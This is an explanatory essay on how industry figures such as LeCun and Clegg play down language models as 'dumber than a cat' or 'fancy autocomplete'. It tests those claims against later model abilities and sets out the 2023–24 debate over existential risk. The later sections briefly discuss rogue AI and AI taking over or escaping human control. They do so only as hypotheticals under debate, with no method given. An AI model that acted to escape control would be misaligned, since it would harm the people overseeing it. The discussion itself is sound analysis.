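# "Dumber than a cat" and "fancy autocomplete": how AI industry figures play down language models, and how well the comparisons have held up

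## What the two comparisons claim

In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on X to a departing OpenAI safety researcher. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes him as writing that the field should have at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before it talks about controlling machines much smarter than people. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He was criticizing language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these neural networks on text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

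Another put-down, at least as common, is that language models are fancy autocomplete, a phone's word-suggesting feature with a bigger vocabulary. Both are deflationary comparisons, meaning they present an AI system as less capable, or simpler in kind, than it seems. People often use them interchangeably, but they mean quite different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the software works.

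### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in current models can run to a hundred thousand or more. That is next-token prediction. Take the opening "I really like", which comes from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and pretend that only four words could follow it, with these invented probabilities:

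| Candidate word | Probability |
|---|---|
| chocolate | 40% |
| you | 30% |
| swimming | 20% |
| Tuesdays | 10% |

The software draws one word at random according to these odds, so "chocolate" comes up four times in ten and "Tuesdays" one time in ten. If it draws "chocolate", the text becomes "I really like chocolate". The model then takes that whole text as input and computes new probabilities for the next item, which might be "cake", "but" or a full stop. A thousand-word answer takes at least a thousand rounds of this. LeCun describes the same loop in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, and gives its technical name, autoregressive prediction.

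The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A new network starts with random settings, so its guesses are worthless. Developers run an enormous body of text through it. An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the true tokens more likely. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the procedure and the quantity that it drives down, known as the loss. In Raschka's version, with natural logarithms, it is

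loss = (1/T) × Σ −ln p(token t | all the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. If the true word after "I really like" was "chocolate", a probability of 40% adds 0.92 to the sum. A probability of 80% would add only 0.22, and a model that had given "chocolate" a 1% chance would take a penalty of 4.6. Nothing in this stage rewards truth, helpfulness or understanding, except so far as they help with guessing the next token. How far they do help is much of what the autocomplete argument is about.

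Phone autocomplete does a cruder version of the same job, suggesting a few likely next words as someone types. A basic version can run on little more than counts: if "to" has followed "like" fifty times in earlier messages and "chocolate" only twice, it suggests "to" first. Mealey, in *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle*, treats basic autocomplete as an offshoot of the spellchecker, and recalls building a spellchecker in graduate school with about 600 lines of code and tables of how often one character follows another.

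Phone autocomplete and language models both take the text so far and work out what is likely to come next, using statistics from earlier text. They differ greatly in how much text they take into account (a few words in the simple case, whole books in current language models) and in how they compute the prediction. On the phone, a person picks each word, while a language model's output is fed back in as input, so it can continue for pages without a person choosing the words.

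Developers follow pretraining with further stages, without which the label would fit rather well. The important one here is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs judged good or correct. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published dialogue between LeCun and Manyika, describes the process. The model produces many outputs and people rate them, though a computer can run or check the outputs instead if they are programs or mathematical proofs. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to favour the good outputs. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer.

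After this training, "prediction" is a slightly odd word for the model's output. The model still assigns a probability to every token and draws one, but the probabilities now favour whatever earned a reward instead of estimating what someone on the internet would have typed next.

The remaining component is a harness, ordinary software that connects the model to tools and makes it an agent. An agent takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Suppose the model writes a command to open a file. The harness detects the command, runs it on a real computer and adds the file's contents to the text. The model continues from there, token by token, perhaps with a command to change the file. The model's text now leads to actions, but the model still produces it by the procedure in the chocolate example.

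Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a finished system's ability comes from plain prediction. He describes the industry's many techniques as mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The scores he published show that GPT-5.2 was little better at next-token prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz therefore credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to the later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining scores have been improving again since GPT-5.3. The two readings can both be right. Raschka, for example, regards pretraining as the foundation that reinforcement learning needs, and later training can improve a system even if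 pretraining barely changes for three years.

### A claim about mechanism and a claim about ability

Calling a language model autocomplete is a claim about the process that produces its words. LeCun made this claim in a Wall Street Journal interview in October 2024. *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (Clark, 2024) reports his view that today's models are "really just predicting the next word" and can seem to reason when they are only regurgitating what they saw in training. He argued that so many people are impressed because we are used to treating anyone who handles language well as smart. He was still making the point in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

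Both sides agree that "predicting the next word" roughly describes pretraining. Pachocki says much the same thing. *Against LLM reductionism* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who also accepts the description but adds that "it's not the dunk some people think it is". He compared the models to animals, which evolution shaped only to survive and reproduce, and which still turned out rather complicated.

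The dispute is about whether language models are "just" autocomplete. *Against LLM reductionism* accepts that the comparison is partly true but objects to the further claims people assume come with it, such as that a model only memorises, can't handle anything unlike its training data, or can't make and carry out a plan. None of these follows from the training task alone. They are claims about what training has produced, and researchers have had to examine models' internals to test them.

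"Dumber than a cat" is a claim about ability: what a system can do, whatever is going on inside it. The wording comes from the headline of the Journal interview, but LeCun does like the cat, and he has been quite specific about what it has that AI lacks. He keeps returning to the same four things:

- A model of the physical world. In the dialogue with Manyika, LeCun defines a world model as something that takes the present state of the world and an action one might take, and predicts the state that would follow. A cat eyeing a high shelf would, on this view, have some sense of where a jump will land it.
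- Persistent memory, the ability to store things and retrieve them later. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so by itself it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers can attach an outside store of notes to get around this.
- Some ability to reason. LeCun compares a language model's answers to those of a distracted person who responds to an easy question automatically, without stopping to think.
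- Planning, which means working out a sequence of actions in advance by considering where they would lead. "Any house cat can plan complex actions", read the slides for a talk by LeCun (2024), just below a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table in one go.

Some of these four failings are connected. LeCun thinks proper reasoning and planning require a world model, because a planner has to imagine the results of an action before taking it. If language models turned out to have decent world models, that would also weaken his claims that they can't reason or plan properly.

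The claim also varies in strength, which makes it harder to check. In February 2024 LeCun described a difference of degree, saying that a cat does these things "much better than the biggest LLMs" (large language models), in an Observer article that *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024) reposts. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the next month, he said language models could do none of the four, or only "in a very primitive way". By October, in the Journal passage that Slashdot carries, he said none of the four was present in AI at all. In the 2026 dialogue with Manyika, LeCun says that current AI doesn't come close to animals "at least in their understanding of the physical world and ability to plan", which leaves out memory and reasoning. One solid case of a language model reasoning would therefore refute the October 2024 version but barely affect the 2026 one.

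LeCun rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence with people at the top, cats some way down and language models below the cats. He told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills together with the ability to pick up new ones efficiently. In his view, orangutans are smarter than humans in the ways that matter for surviving in a forest, and a single number can't rank the intelligence of two very different minds. By that standard, "smarter than a house cat" has no exact meaning and is most fairly read as shorthand for the four abilities. He doesn't always stick to this. A few minutes later in the same conversation, he returned to a single scale, describing machines that reach the level of a cat or a parrot before engineers work their way up to something cleverer.

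Neither claim implies the other. A system that only predicts the next token could still plan better than a cat, if learning to plan helped it predict. A robot built on different principles could still fail at simple kitchen tasks. Evidence about how language models work therefore can't establish by itself whether they are dumber than a cat, and impressive feats don't prove that they do anything other than predict the next token.

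### Description, limit and danger

People who use either comparison usually mean it as more than a literal description of today's systems. It can also imply a limit on what systems of that kind will ever do and a conclusion about how dangerous AI is.

The claim that language models have a limit is a forecast. LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI" by scaling up language models, which means making them bigger and training them on more data (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the view at Davos the following January (Fortune, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, infers a limit directly from how the models work. *Against LLM reductionism* quotes him as saying that they are "just trying to autocomplete our sentences", and that this lacks the depth human-level AI needs.

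In the February 2024 Observer article, LeCun goes further and concludes that fear of powerful AI is largely imaginary because the technology is nowhere near human level, or even cat level. He told the Journal that the idea of AI soon becoming a hazard to humanity was "complete B.S." He was still unworried in October 2026, after he had left Meta and started a company called AMI Labs, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

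The danger at issue is existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Hinton and Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners, take it seriously. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and jai recounts in *Will AI kill everyone?* that Hinton agreed AI "could figure out how to kill humans". Bengio published an essay that same month on how "rogue" AI systems might arise. Existential risk is much narrower than harm in general, and LeCun doesn't think AI is harmless. He told Fridman that a few companies controlling everyone's information through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else.

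The description, the limit and the conclusion about danger each need their own evidence, because any one of them can be true while another is false. For example, a chess computer only generates moves and scores them, but it can still play well, and LeCun mentions to Manyika that a $30 one will beat you.

A limit on language models wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous either. LeCun has "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he expects them to use a different design. If he is right about language models, people worried about existential risk may have more time, but the machines they worry about would still arrive. When Fridman asked him about the danger directly, LeCun gave other reasons for reassurance. He argued that progress will be gradual, that engineers will add guardrails as they go, that well-behaved AI systems can police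 rogue ones, and that a machine will have no desire to dominate unless somebody builds one in. Whether those arguments hold up doesn't depend on whether AI has overtaken a cat on the four counts.

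## Before 2023: where the comparisons came from, and a prediction that failed

### Moravec's paradox and the house cat

The comparison to a cat grew out of an old problem in robotics. By the 1980s computers played respectable chess, but no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, drew attention to this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is that tasks people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people manage without thinking, are hard.

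Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine those skills, and we no longer notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and rather badly. How hard it feels to us is a poor guide to how much computing a machine needs to match it.

LeCun made a similar argument in January 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. He told Fridman that humans "completely suck at chess" because we didn't evolve to be good at it. The best Go players used to think they were two or three stones (the game's unit of handicap) short of perfect play, but after computers overtook them, the gap turned out to be more like nine or ten. LeCun also thought that whatever separates us from other animals can't be very complicated,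 since it appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1% of the genome. In his view, cats and dogs already have most of the difficult machinery.

In the same conversation, LeCun said that even the most intelligent AI systems "don't have as much common sense as a house cat". He said a cat can work out how to act on the world to get what it wants, and has a "fantastic model of intuitive physics" that covers its own body and its prey. By his count, it does this with about 800 million neurons, compared with 2 billion for a dog. Since nobody could reproduce even a cat's abilities, he proposed setting aside high-level reasoning and long-term planning until machines could learn the way cats do.

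He also remarked that "cats don't do a whole lot of reasoning". This conflicts a little with later versions of the comparison, which include reasoning among four things that a cat has and AI lacks. In 2022 the cat stood mostly for common sense about physical things, and the list of its advantages grew later.

LeCun's proposed route to a mechanical cat was self-supervised learning, in which a machine trains on raw data by predicting hidden parts of it. Language models already did this with words. He wanted machines to do the same with video, predicting what happens next in a clip and then using the rest of the clip to correct themselves. Video is harder because a model can give a probability to every word in a dictionary, but not to every possible continuation of a clip. Only a few words fit the gap in a sentence about a cat chasing something in the kitchen, while footage of the same scene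 could continue in countless ways.

If it worked, a machine could learn about danger without having to experience it. LeCun's example was a driver on a cliff road, who knows that turning the wheel towards the edge would send the car over. A system that learns only by trial and error, with no model of the world, would have to go over the cliff thousands of times before it learned not to. He called self-supervised learning "our best shot", though he wasn't sure whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or "just cat level intelligence". When Fridman asked if YouTube had enough data to learn how to be a cat, he said he thought so, with some selection.

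In these exchanges, LeCun was using the cat to explain what he thought the field should work on first, not to answer fears about AI. He still used it this way in the slides for his 2024 talk, where he put it under a heading about the human-level intelligence that future AI assistants will need and followed it with the question "What are we missing?"

### Completing sentences with GPT-2 and GPT-3

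The comparison to autocomplete has no obvious inventor. It was a natural description of the early models, because people used them to complete text. With OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-3, released in 2020, a user typed the start of a passage and the model continued it, rather than replying as a chatbot would.

Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 in January 2020 by giving it text to complete, and Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reproduces the results. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another. GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" In another, the narrator leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". Marcus concluded that such "sentence prediction systems" could "regurgitate knowledge" but couldn't follow who did what to whom, or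 why. This is essentially the same criticism as "fancy autocomplete", and LeCun was still talking about regurgitation in 2024.

In 2022 the blog tested a later version of GPT-3 on Marcus's nine GPT-2 failures, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly you mark the answers. Marcus and a co-author had meanwhile published new failures from the original GPT-3. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and the model continues, "You are now dead." The later version scored four and a half out of six on six of these new failures.

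Astral Codex Ten cautioned that a model could pass Marcus's tests without proving him wrong about what it lacks. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, ran on a handful of simple rules. A programmer could fix any particular blunder that a critic pointed out, and the critic would still be right that ELIZA had nothing like real intelligence. So if a model passes Marcus's tests, either those tests didn't measure what he thought the model lacked, or the model didn't lack it.

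### Stochastic parrots

The academic counterpart to "autocomplete" is "stochastic parrot", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) restates the idea as the claim that a language model reproduces patterns from its training text in a statistically sophisticated way, but with no meaning behind the output.

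Bender and colleagues traced the basic technique back to a proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949. By the early 1980s, engineers were using small language models in speech recognition and translation software. N-gram models came later and used statistics on short runs of words, much like the simplest phone autocomplete. One for English held 1.8 trillion of these runs. Bender and colleagues place GPT-3 in the same family, since it is also trained to predict strings of text, and say the important differences are how much data it uses and how many people it can affect.

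The paper's title has the word "dangers" in it, and the authors meant it. They were worried about:

- Cost to the environment, and who bears it. They cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to pay the environmental price of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.
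- Training data too large for anyone to check. Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and carries their prejudices, and a developer who collects more than they can document won't know what is in it.
- Wasted research effort. Bender's slides on the paper, which share its list of risks, point out that models had topped leaderboards by exploiting accidental quirks in the test data (Bender treats researchers' time as a scarce resource here).
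- Readers who find meaning where there is none. People naturally assume that somebody means something by a fluent sentence, so they may trust synthetic text, or suffer from the abuse and discrimination in it.

Existential risk isn't among these worries, but the paper isn't reassuring either. Bender and Gebru, whose paper gave language models their best-known put-down, thought the models understood nothing and were dangerous partly for that reason, since people would take them for something they weren't. So one can think language models are dumber than they look without concluding, as LeCun later did, that there is no need to fear them.

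The paper became famous before it was published, when Gebru tweeted in December 2020 that she had been fired from Google after a dispute over it. Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021) reports that search traffic for "large language models" rose from nothing to its peak the following week. Many people presumably first heard of the technology and the criticism of it at the same time.

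In 2022 Sam Altman replied to the phrase by tweeting "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the tweet as suggesting that people work in a similar way, in an attempt to defuse a description that undermined OpenAI's claims. Bender still holds that the people testing the models read "reasoning" into the results.

LeCun had made a more careful version of Altman's point that January. Fridman put to him the standard criticism that filling in blanks is "just statistics", which mimics the past without learning any deeper concepts. LeCun called such discussions "kind of pointless", since it was quite possible that intelligence is itself just statistics, though "of a particular kind". He did agree that a world model has to capture cause and effect. But he thought a model could be statistical at one level of description and still contain "deep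 mechanistic explanation" at another.

That is a good answer, and it works rather well against LeCun's own remark in 2024 that language models are "really just predicting the next word". He could still hold both statements. In the same interview he called the ability to predict "the essence of intelligence", so he was objecting to learning about the world from words alone, not to prediction itself.

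### The table and "GPT 5000"

LeCun told Fridman that he didn't think anyone could make a machine intelligent purely from text, because text contains only a tiny amount of what we need to know about the world. As an example, he said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, it is completely obvious to you that the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He predicted that if you trained a machine on text, even one as powerful as "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is", it was "never going to learn about this".

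OpenAI's latest numbered model at the time was GPT-3, so LeCun's claim covered models thousands of versions later, and he clearly didn't think size was the obstacle. He estimated about a thousand synapses (connections between brain cells) per neuron, which gives a cat roughly 800 billion. A language model's weights are the nearest equivalent, though only a loose one. Bender and colleagues list 175 billion for GPT-3 and about 1.6 trillion for Switch-C, a Google model. Switch-C therefore already had more weights than a cat has synapses, but LeCun still ranked such networks below a cat because of what they learned from.

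Fridman wondered whether researchers could give the machine a head start by writing out ten million or so facts like the one about the table. The Cyc project had spent decades on something similar, and LeCun had just dismissed that approach as "basically hopeless". LeCun answered that the cat knows about the table too. When Fridman suggested that cats had evolved to know it, LeCun disagreed and said that cats learn it, as we do. The table and the cat are therefore part of the same argument, that any cat can pick up this piece of common sense by watching the world but nobody could learn it from reading.

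The weak step in the argument is the inference that a model can't learn something from text because no text explains it. It may well be true that in 2022 hardly anyone had written down that objects move with the table they stand on, but people constantly write things that only make sense if they do. For example, somebody bumps a table and the coffee spills, or removal men take the lamp off a desk before they lift the desk. A model that has to predict the next word in millions of such passages will predict better if it has learned the rule behind them. Researchers had to test models to find out whether they would learn it.

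### What later models could do

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fourteen months after the interview. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, cites LeCun's prediction as a cautionary example and writes that GPT-4 "obviously does it with ease a year later". His footnote gives no transcript of the test. OpenAI also built GPT-4 to handle images as well as text, so it is a slightly imperfect test of a claim about text alone.

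A better-documented case is *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research*, which Joublin, Ceravola and colleagues at the Honda Research Institute in Europe published in May 2023. It presents a long series of conversations with ChatGPT, most of them with the older, text-only GPT-3.5. The physics questions were very similar to LeCun's, except that in them someone pushes the object instead of the table.

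They described a vase, 10 cm across, in the middle of a table 1 metre across, and asked what would happen if someone pushed it 51 cm in any direction. The model answered that the vase would fall off, because the table's radius is only 50 cm. It then predicted that a glass vase would probably shatter on a paved floor, and that a metal one might only be dented. In an earlier question, with a window to the west and an observer facing north, it had placed the vase's shadow on the correct side. It's hard to see how the model could have got the 51 cm answer by recalling a sentence about tables.

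The model also made glaring mistakes in the same conversations. Joublin and colleagues asked what state a knife would be in just after chopping a vegetable. The model picked "clean" from a list that included "dirty", and put it at 90%. They also mentioned that the vase was made of glass and asked how to cut a steak with no knife in the room. The model suggested breaking the edge of the plate because glass is brittle, apparently confusing the plate with the vase.

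Other tests from these years show the same mixture, with fewer mistakes from the newer models. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions that test understanding of physics concepts and need little calculation. GPT-3.5 got 15 wrong, gave strikingly bad explanations, and had particular trouble with directions and spatial relationships. GPT-4 did far better. It had trouble with a question about a box pushed against friction, but its answer would have been right if air resistance counted, and it answered correctly every time once the question said to ignore air resistance.

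*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) covers unusual uses for everyday objects, such as carrying water in a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 correctly described the cap as waterproof but still called it unsuitable. On another question, where the right answer was a wig, GPT-3.5 scored 0% and the newer GPT-4o scored 100%. Both models did very badly on a question about whether to cut a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, a peeler or a whisk. Four in five people chose the ruler. The models rejected the ruler as not sharp enough and tended to choose the peeler.

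None of these is a dated, published run of LeCun's exact question. But his claim was that this kind of knowledge can't be learned from text, and a text-only model had it by 2023. The exact question is no longer much of a test for newer models, because the interview itself is now a text that explains what happens to an object when you push the table.

### What the failed prediction refutes

Marcus had mostly reported what GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong and recommended looking at other approaches, so fixing his examples didn't settle much. LeCun said "never" about a model of any size. A single success could disprove that claim, and it failed almost immediately. So did its premise that the everyday physics people leave unsaid can't be recovered from text.

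The premise was plausible when he stated it. *PIGLeT* (2021) describes a system that learns about objects by interacting with a simulated 3D world. The paper raises the worry that language models might pass tests of physical common sense "for wrong reasons", by picking up surface patterns in their enormous training data. The researchers kept the word "mug" out of their own system's language training, yet it still predicted what would happen to mugs with 80% accuracy. It also beat T5, an ordinary language model, on the task overall. In 2021 that looked like decent evidence that a model can learn something from experience of a world, even a simulated one, that it doesn't learn from text.

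LeCun doesn't seem to have addressed the table directly since. The closest thing to a reply is a general explanation in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an article based on a conversation with him. It says language models look smarter over time because they become more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask, not because they develop deeper models of reality. The knife that came out of the vegetables "clean" fits that account, but the 51 cm push fits it less well. Even if the account is right, the original premise would still be wrong, because if models learned the answer by reading questions and answers, then the answer was in the text.

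In the same article, LeCun says that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. The vase example is a counterexample to the literal claim, at least for actions described in words. But he probably means something closer to the split-second predictions a body needs in order to move, and the example doesn't contradict that claim.

The table example doesn't refute LeCun's larger claim, that learning from the senses is a better route to common sense than reading. Learning one such fact from text doesn't show that text contains enough of them, or that a model can learn them as efficiently as a kitten does. According to Brown University's account of his April 2026 lecture, LeCun still argues that machines need to learn from kinds of data other than text. Newer systems can't easily settle the question, because developers now train most of them on images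 too. In *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.1 steers a small robot, knocks over a toy penguin and backs up to check that it has fallen. That is impressive, but GPT-5.1 had also learned from images.

LeCun also picked about the worst kind of example for his case, because he needed something that text can't convey and chose a fact that he could convey to Fridman in two sentences. Knowing how hard to grip a ripe tomato would have been a better example, since nobody has put the right pressure into words despite all that people have written about tomatoes.

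## 2023 and 2024: the comparisons become arguments against fearing AI

In January 2022 LeCun used the house cat to explain what AI researchers should work on next. By the summer of 2023 he and others in the industry were addressing whether anyone should be afraid of AI, and they soon made such comparisons part of their answer.

### The warnings of spring 2023 and the first replies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the warnings came the following spring. In March 2023 some 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. In May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I.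 could destroy humanity*, shows how far the alarm had spread by June. Of 119 chief executives who answered a survey at a Yale summit, 42% said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. (The heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola took part, so this is better evidence of the mood than of the risk.)

LeCun replied on 13 June 2023, at an event in Paris. According to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*, Meta hosted the event and he was speaking to the BBC. He called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and said that people who expect AI to take over the world are projecting human nature onto machines. Taylor also reports him saying that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared people who worry about AI to someone asking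 in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. In these remarks LeCun was mostly arguing that people can control AI, and he agreed that machines would eventually outsmart us.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape who now runs a venture capital firm, published an essay that same month called *Why AI Will Save the World*. Fortune (2023) quotes its best-known passage, which begins "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you". He reasons that AI isn't alive and is no more likely to come alive than your toaster. The comparison is about what kind of thing AI is, not how capable it is. In the same article he allows that AI may be the most powerful technology anyone has ever invented, while insisting that it is a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

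Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, used both kinds of comparison in one interview. He spoke on the BBC's Today programme on 19 July 2023, the day after Meta announced that it would give away its language model Llama 2. *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that the models are "quite stupid" in many ways and act like "great gigantic auto-fill tools". He said they "literally try and guess the next word" and have "no innate autonomous intelligence at all".

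Clegg used the interview partly to defend the giveaway. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired a British government review of AI, had likened it to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb, according to The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023). Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He also said that Meta had 350 people stress-testing its models over several months, which seems like more testing than an auto-fill tool would need.

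By November, Fortune (2023) described Clegg's public campaign as largely an effort to play down the technology's risks and capabilities. Meta had a commercial reason to do this, since strict rules for dangerous AI would have made it harder to release Llama to everyone. That motive doesn't make Clegg's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Bengio debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio spoke for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose institute had organised the March letter. LeCun spoke against it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

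Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, but the details are less impressive. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience initially supported the motion that AI is an existential threat, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and nobody knows how many people replied. An early figure of 61% support later became 64%. In a separate notice, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the net swing doesn't show how many did, because people may have moved in both directions and cancelled out. Nearly two-thirds of those who voted still thought AI was an existential threat after hearing LeCun and Mitchell argue that it wasn't.

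The two winners disagreed about a great deal. Von Wendt, who supported the other side and admits to being heavily biased, tabulated the four speakers' positions. In his table, only Mitchell relies on AI being weak. She expected it to stay below human level for a long time and considered the worry closer to science fiction than to science. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, said some important elements were still missing, and argued that people would keep it under control. Audience members could vote for the same side whichever of the two they agreed with, even though LeCun's account of the future, if true, would refute much of Mitchell's.

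### The house cat and "complete B.S."

The house cat comparison became part of the argument about AI's dangers in 2024. That May, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his complaint that the company's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". They also relay news that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding its work into broader research. Leike had written on X that figuring out how to control such systems was urgent. LeCun replied with the post about first needing "a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat.

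The Wall Street Journal interview followed in October. TechSpot reports that LeCun was asked whether AI will become smart enough to threaten humanity, and he replied, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." He presumably meant that the threat isn't coming soon, since he doesn't rule out AI becoming that smart. He told the Journal, in a passage that Slashdot carries, that an AI matching human abilities across the board could easily take decades.

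He took the prospect of human-level AI seriously. On 18 October, within days of the interview, he lectured at Columbia University on how machines could reach human-level intelligence while remaining "steerable and safe", a phrase from the lecture's title (Currin, 2024, *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He said "complete BS" again in April 2026, in the lecture that Brown University reported, this time about the industry's bet of hundreds of billions of dollars on language models reaching human level.

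Listeners could draw at least three arguments for not worrying about AI from these remarks. None of the speakers laid the arguments out in steps, but doing so shows that each has a gap at a different step.

### Too weak to be a threat

Clegg's "quite stupid" and LeCun's house cat suggest an argument like this:

1. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to be at least as capable as a person.
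2. Today's systems are less capable than a house cat.
3. So today's systems don't threaten humanity.
4. So it is too early to worry about AI threatening humanity.

Step 3 follows from the first two, and in 2023 few people on either side would have disputed it. The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. Clegg objected to the existential warnings by telling the BBC that they "relate to models that don't currently exist". He was right, but that doesn't answer the warnings, because they were about future models. The signers of the March letter were concerned that existing systems might be on a path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

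Step 4 requires two more premises: that dangerous systems are a long way off, and that preparing for them won't take long. The cat comparison gives some support to the first, since a machine that can't match a cat presumably has a lot left to learn. But it's hard to convert a gap in ability into a number of years. In 2020, GPT-3 generated text telling people they would die of grape juice. Three years later, its successors could work out how far to push a vase before it fell off a table.

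LeCun's estimates in years are less reassuring than his cat comparison. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that getting all the pieces of human-level AI to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Von Wendt lists Bengio's estimate for superhuman AI as 5 to 20 years, so the early part of LeCun's range overlaps with the later part of Bengio's. Their real disagreement must therefore have been about something other than dates, since LeCun thought the danger preposterous while Bengio had changed his mind about his life's work.

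The second missing premise looks weaker. In the same conversation, LeCun said it took decades of fine-tuning to make jet engines as safe as they are now. If making human-level AI safe takes as long, and human-level AI might be ten or twenty years away, then starting safety work in 2024 was not premature. LeCun argues that engineers don't need to finish this work beforehand because they will do it while they build the machines. That may be true, but it is a claim about how engineering works, and the comparison with cats is irrelevant to it.

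His demand for "a hint of a design" is also hard to reconcile with what he had told Fridman two months earlier, when he described a design of his own in some detail, called it a blueprint, and said "I see a path towards potentially human-level intelligence". He hedged by saying his ideas "might have a chance of working", but a set of ideas that might lead to human-level AI is surely at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a cat. LeCun can still say that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but the claim that nobody knows how to begin doesn't fit his own research programme.

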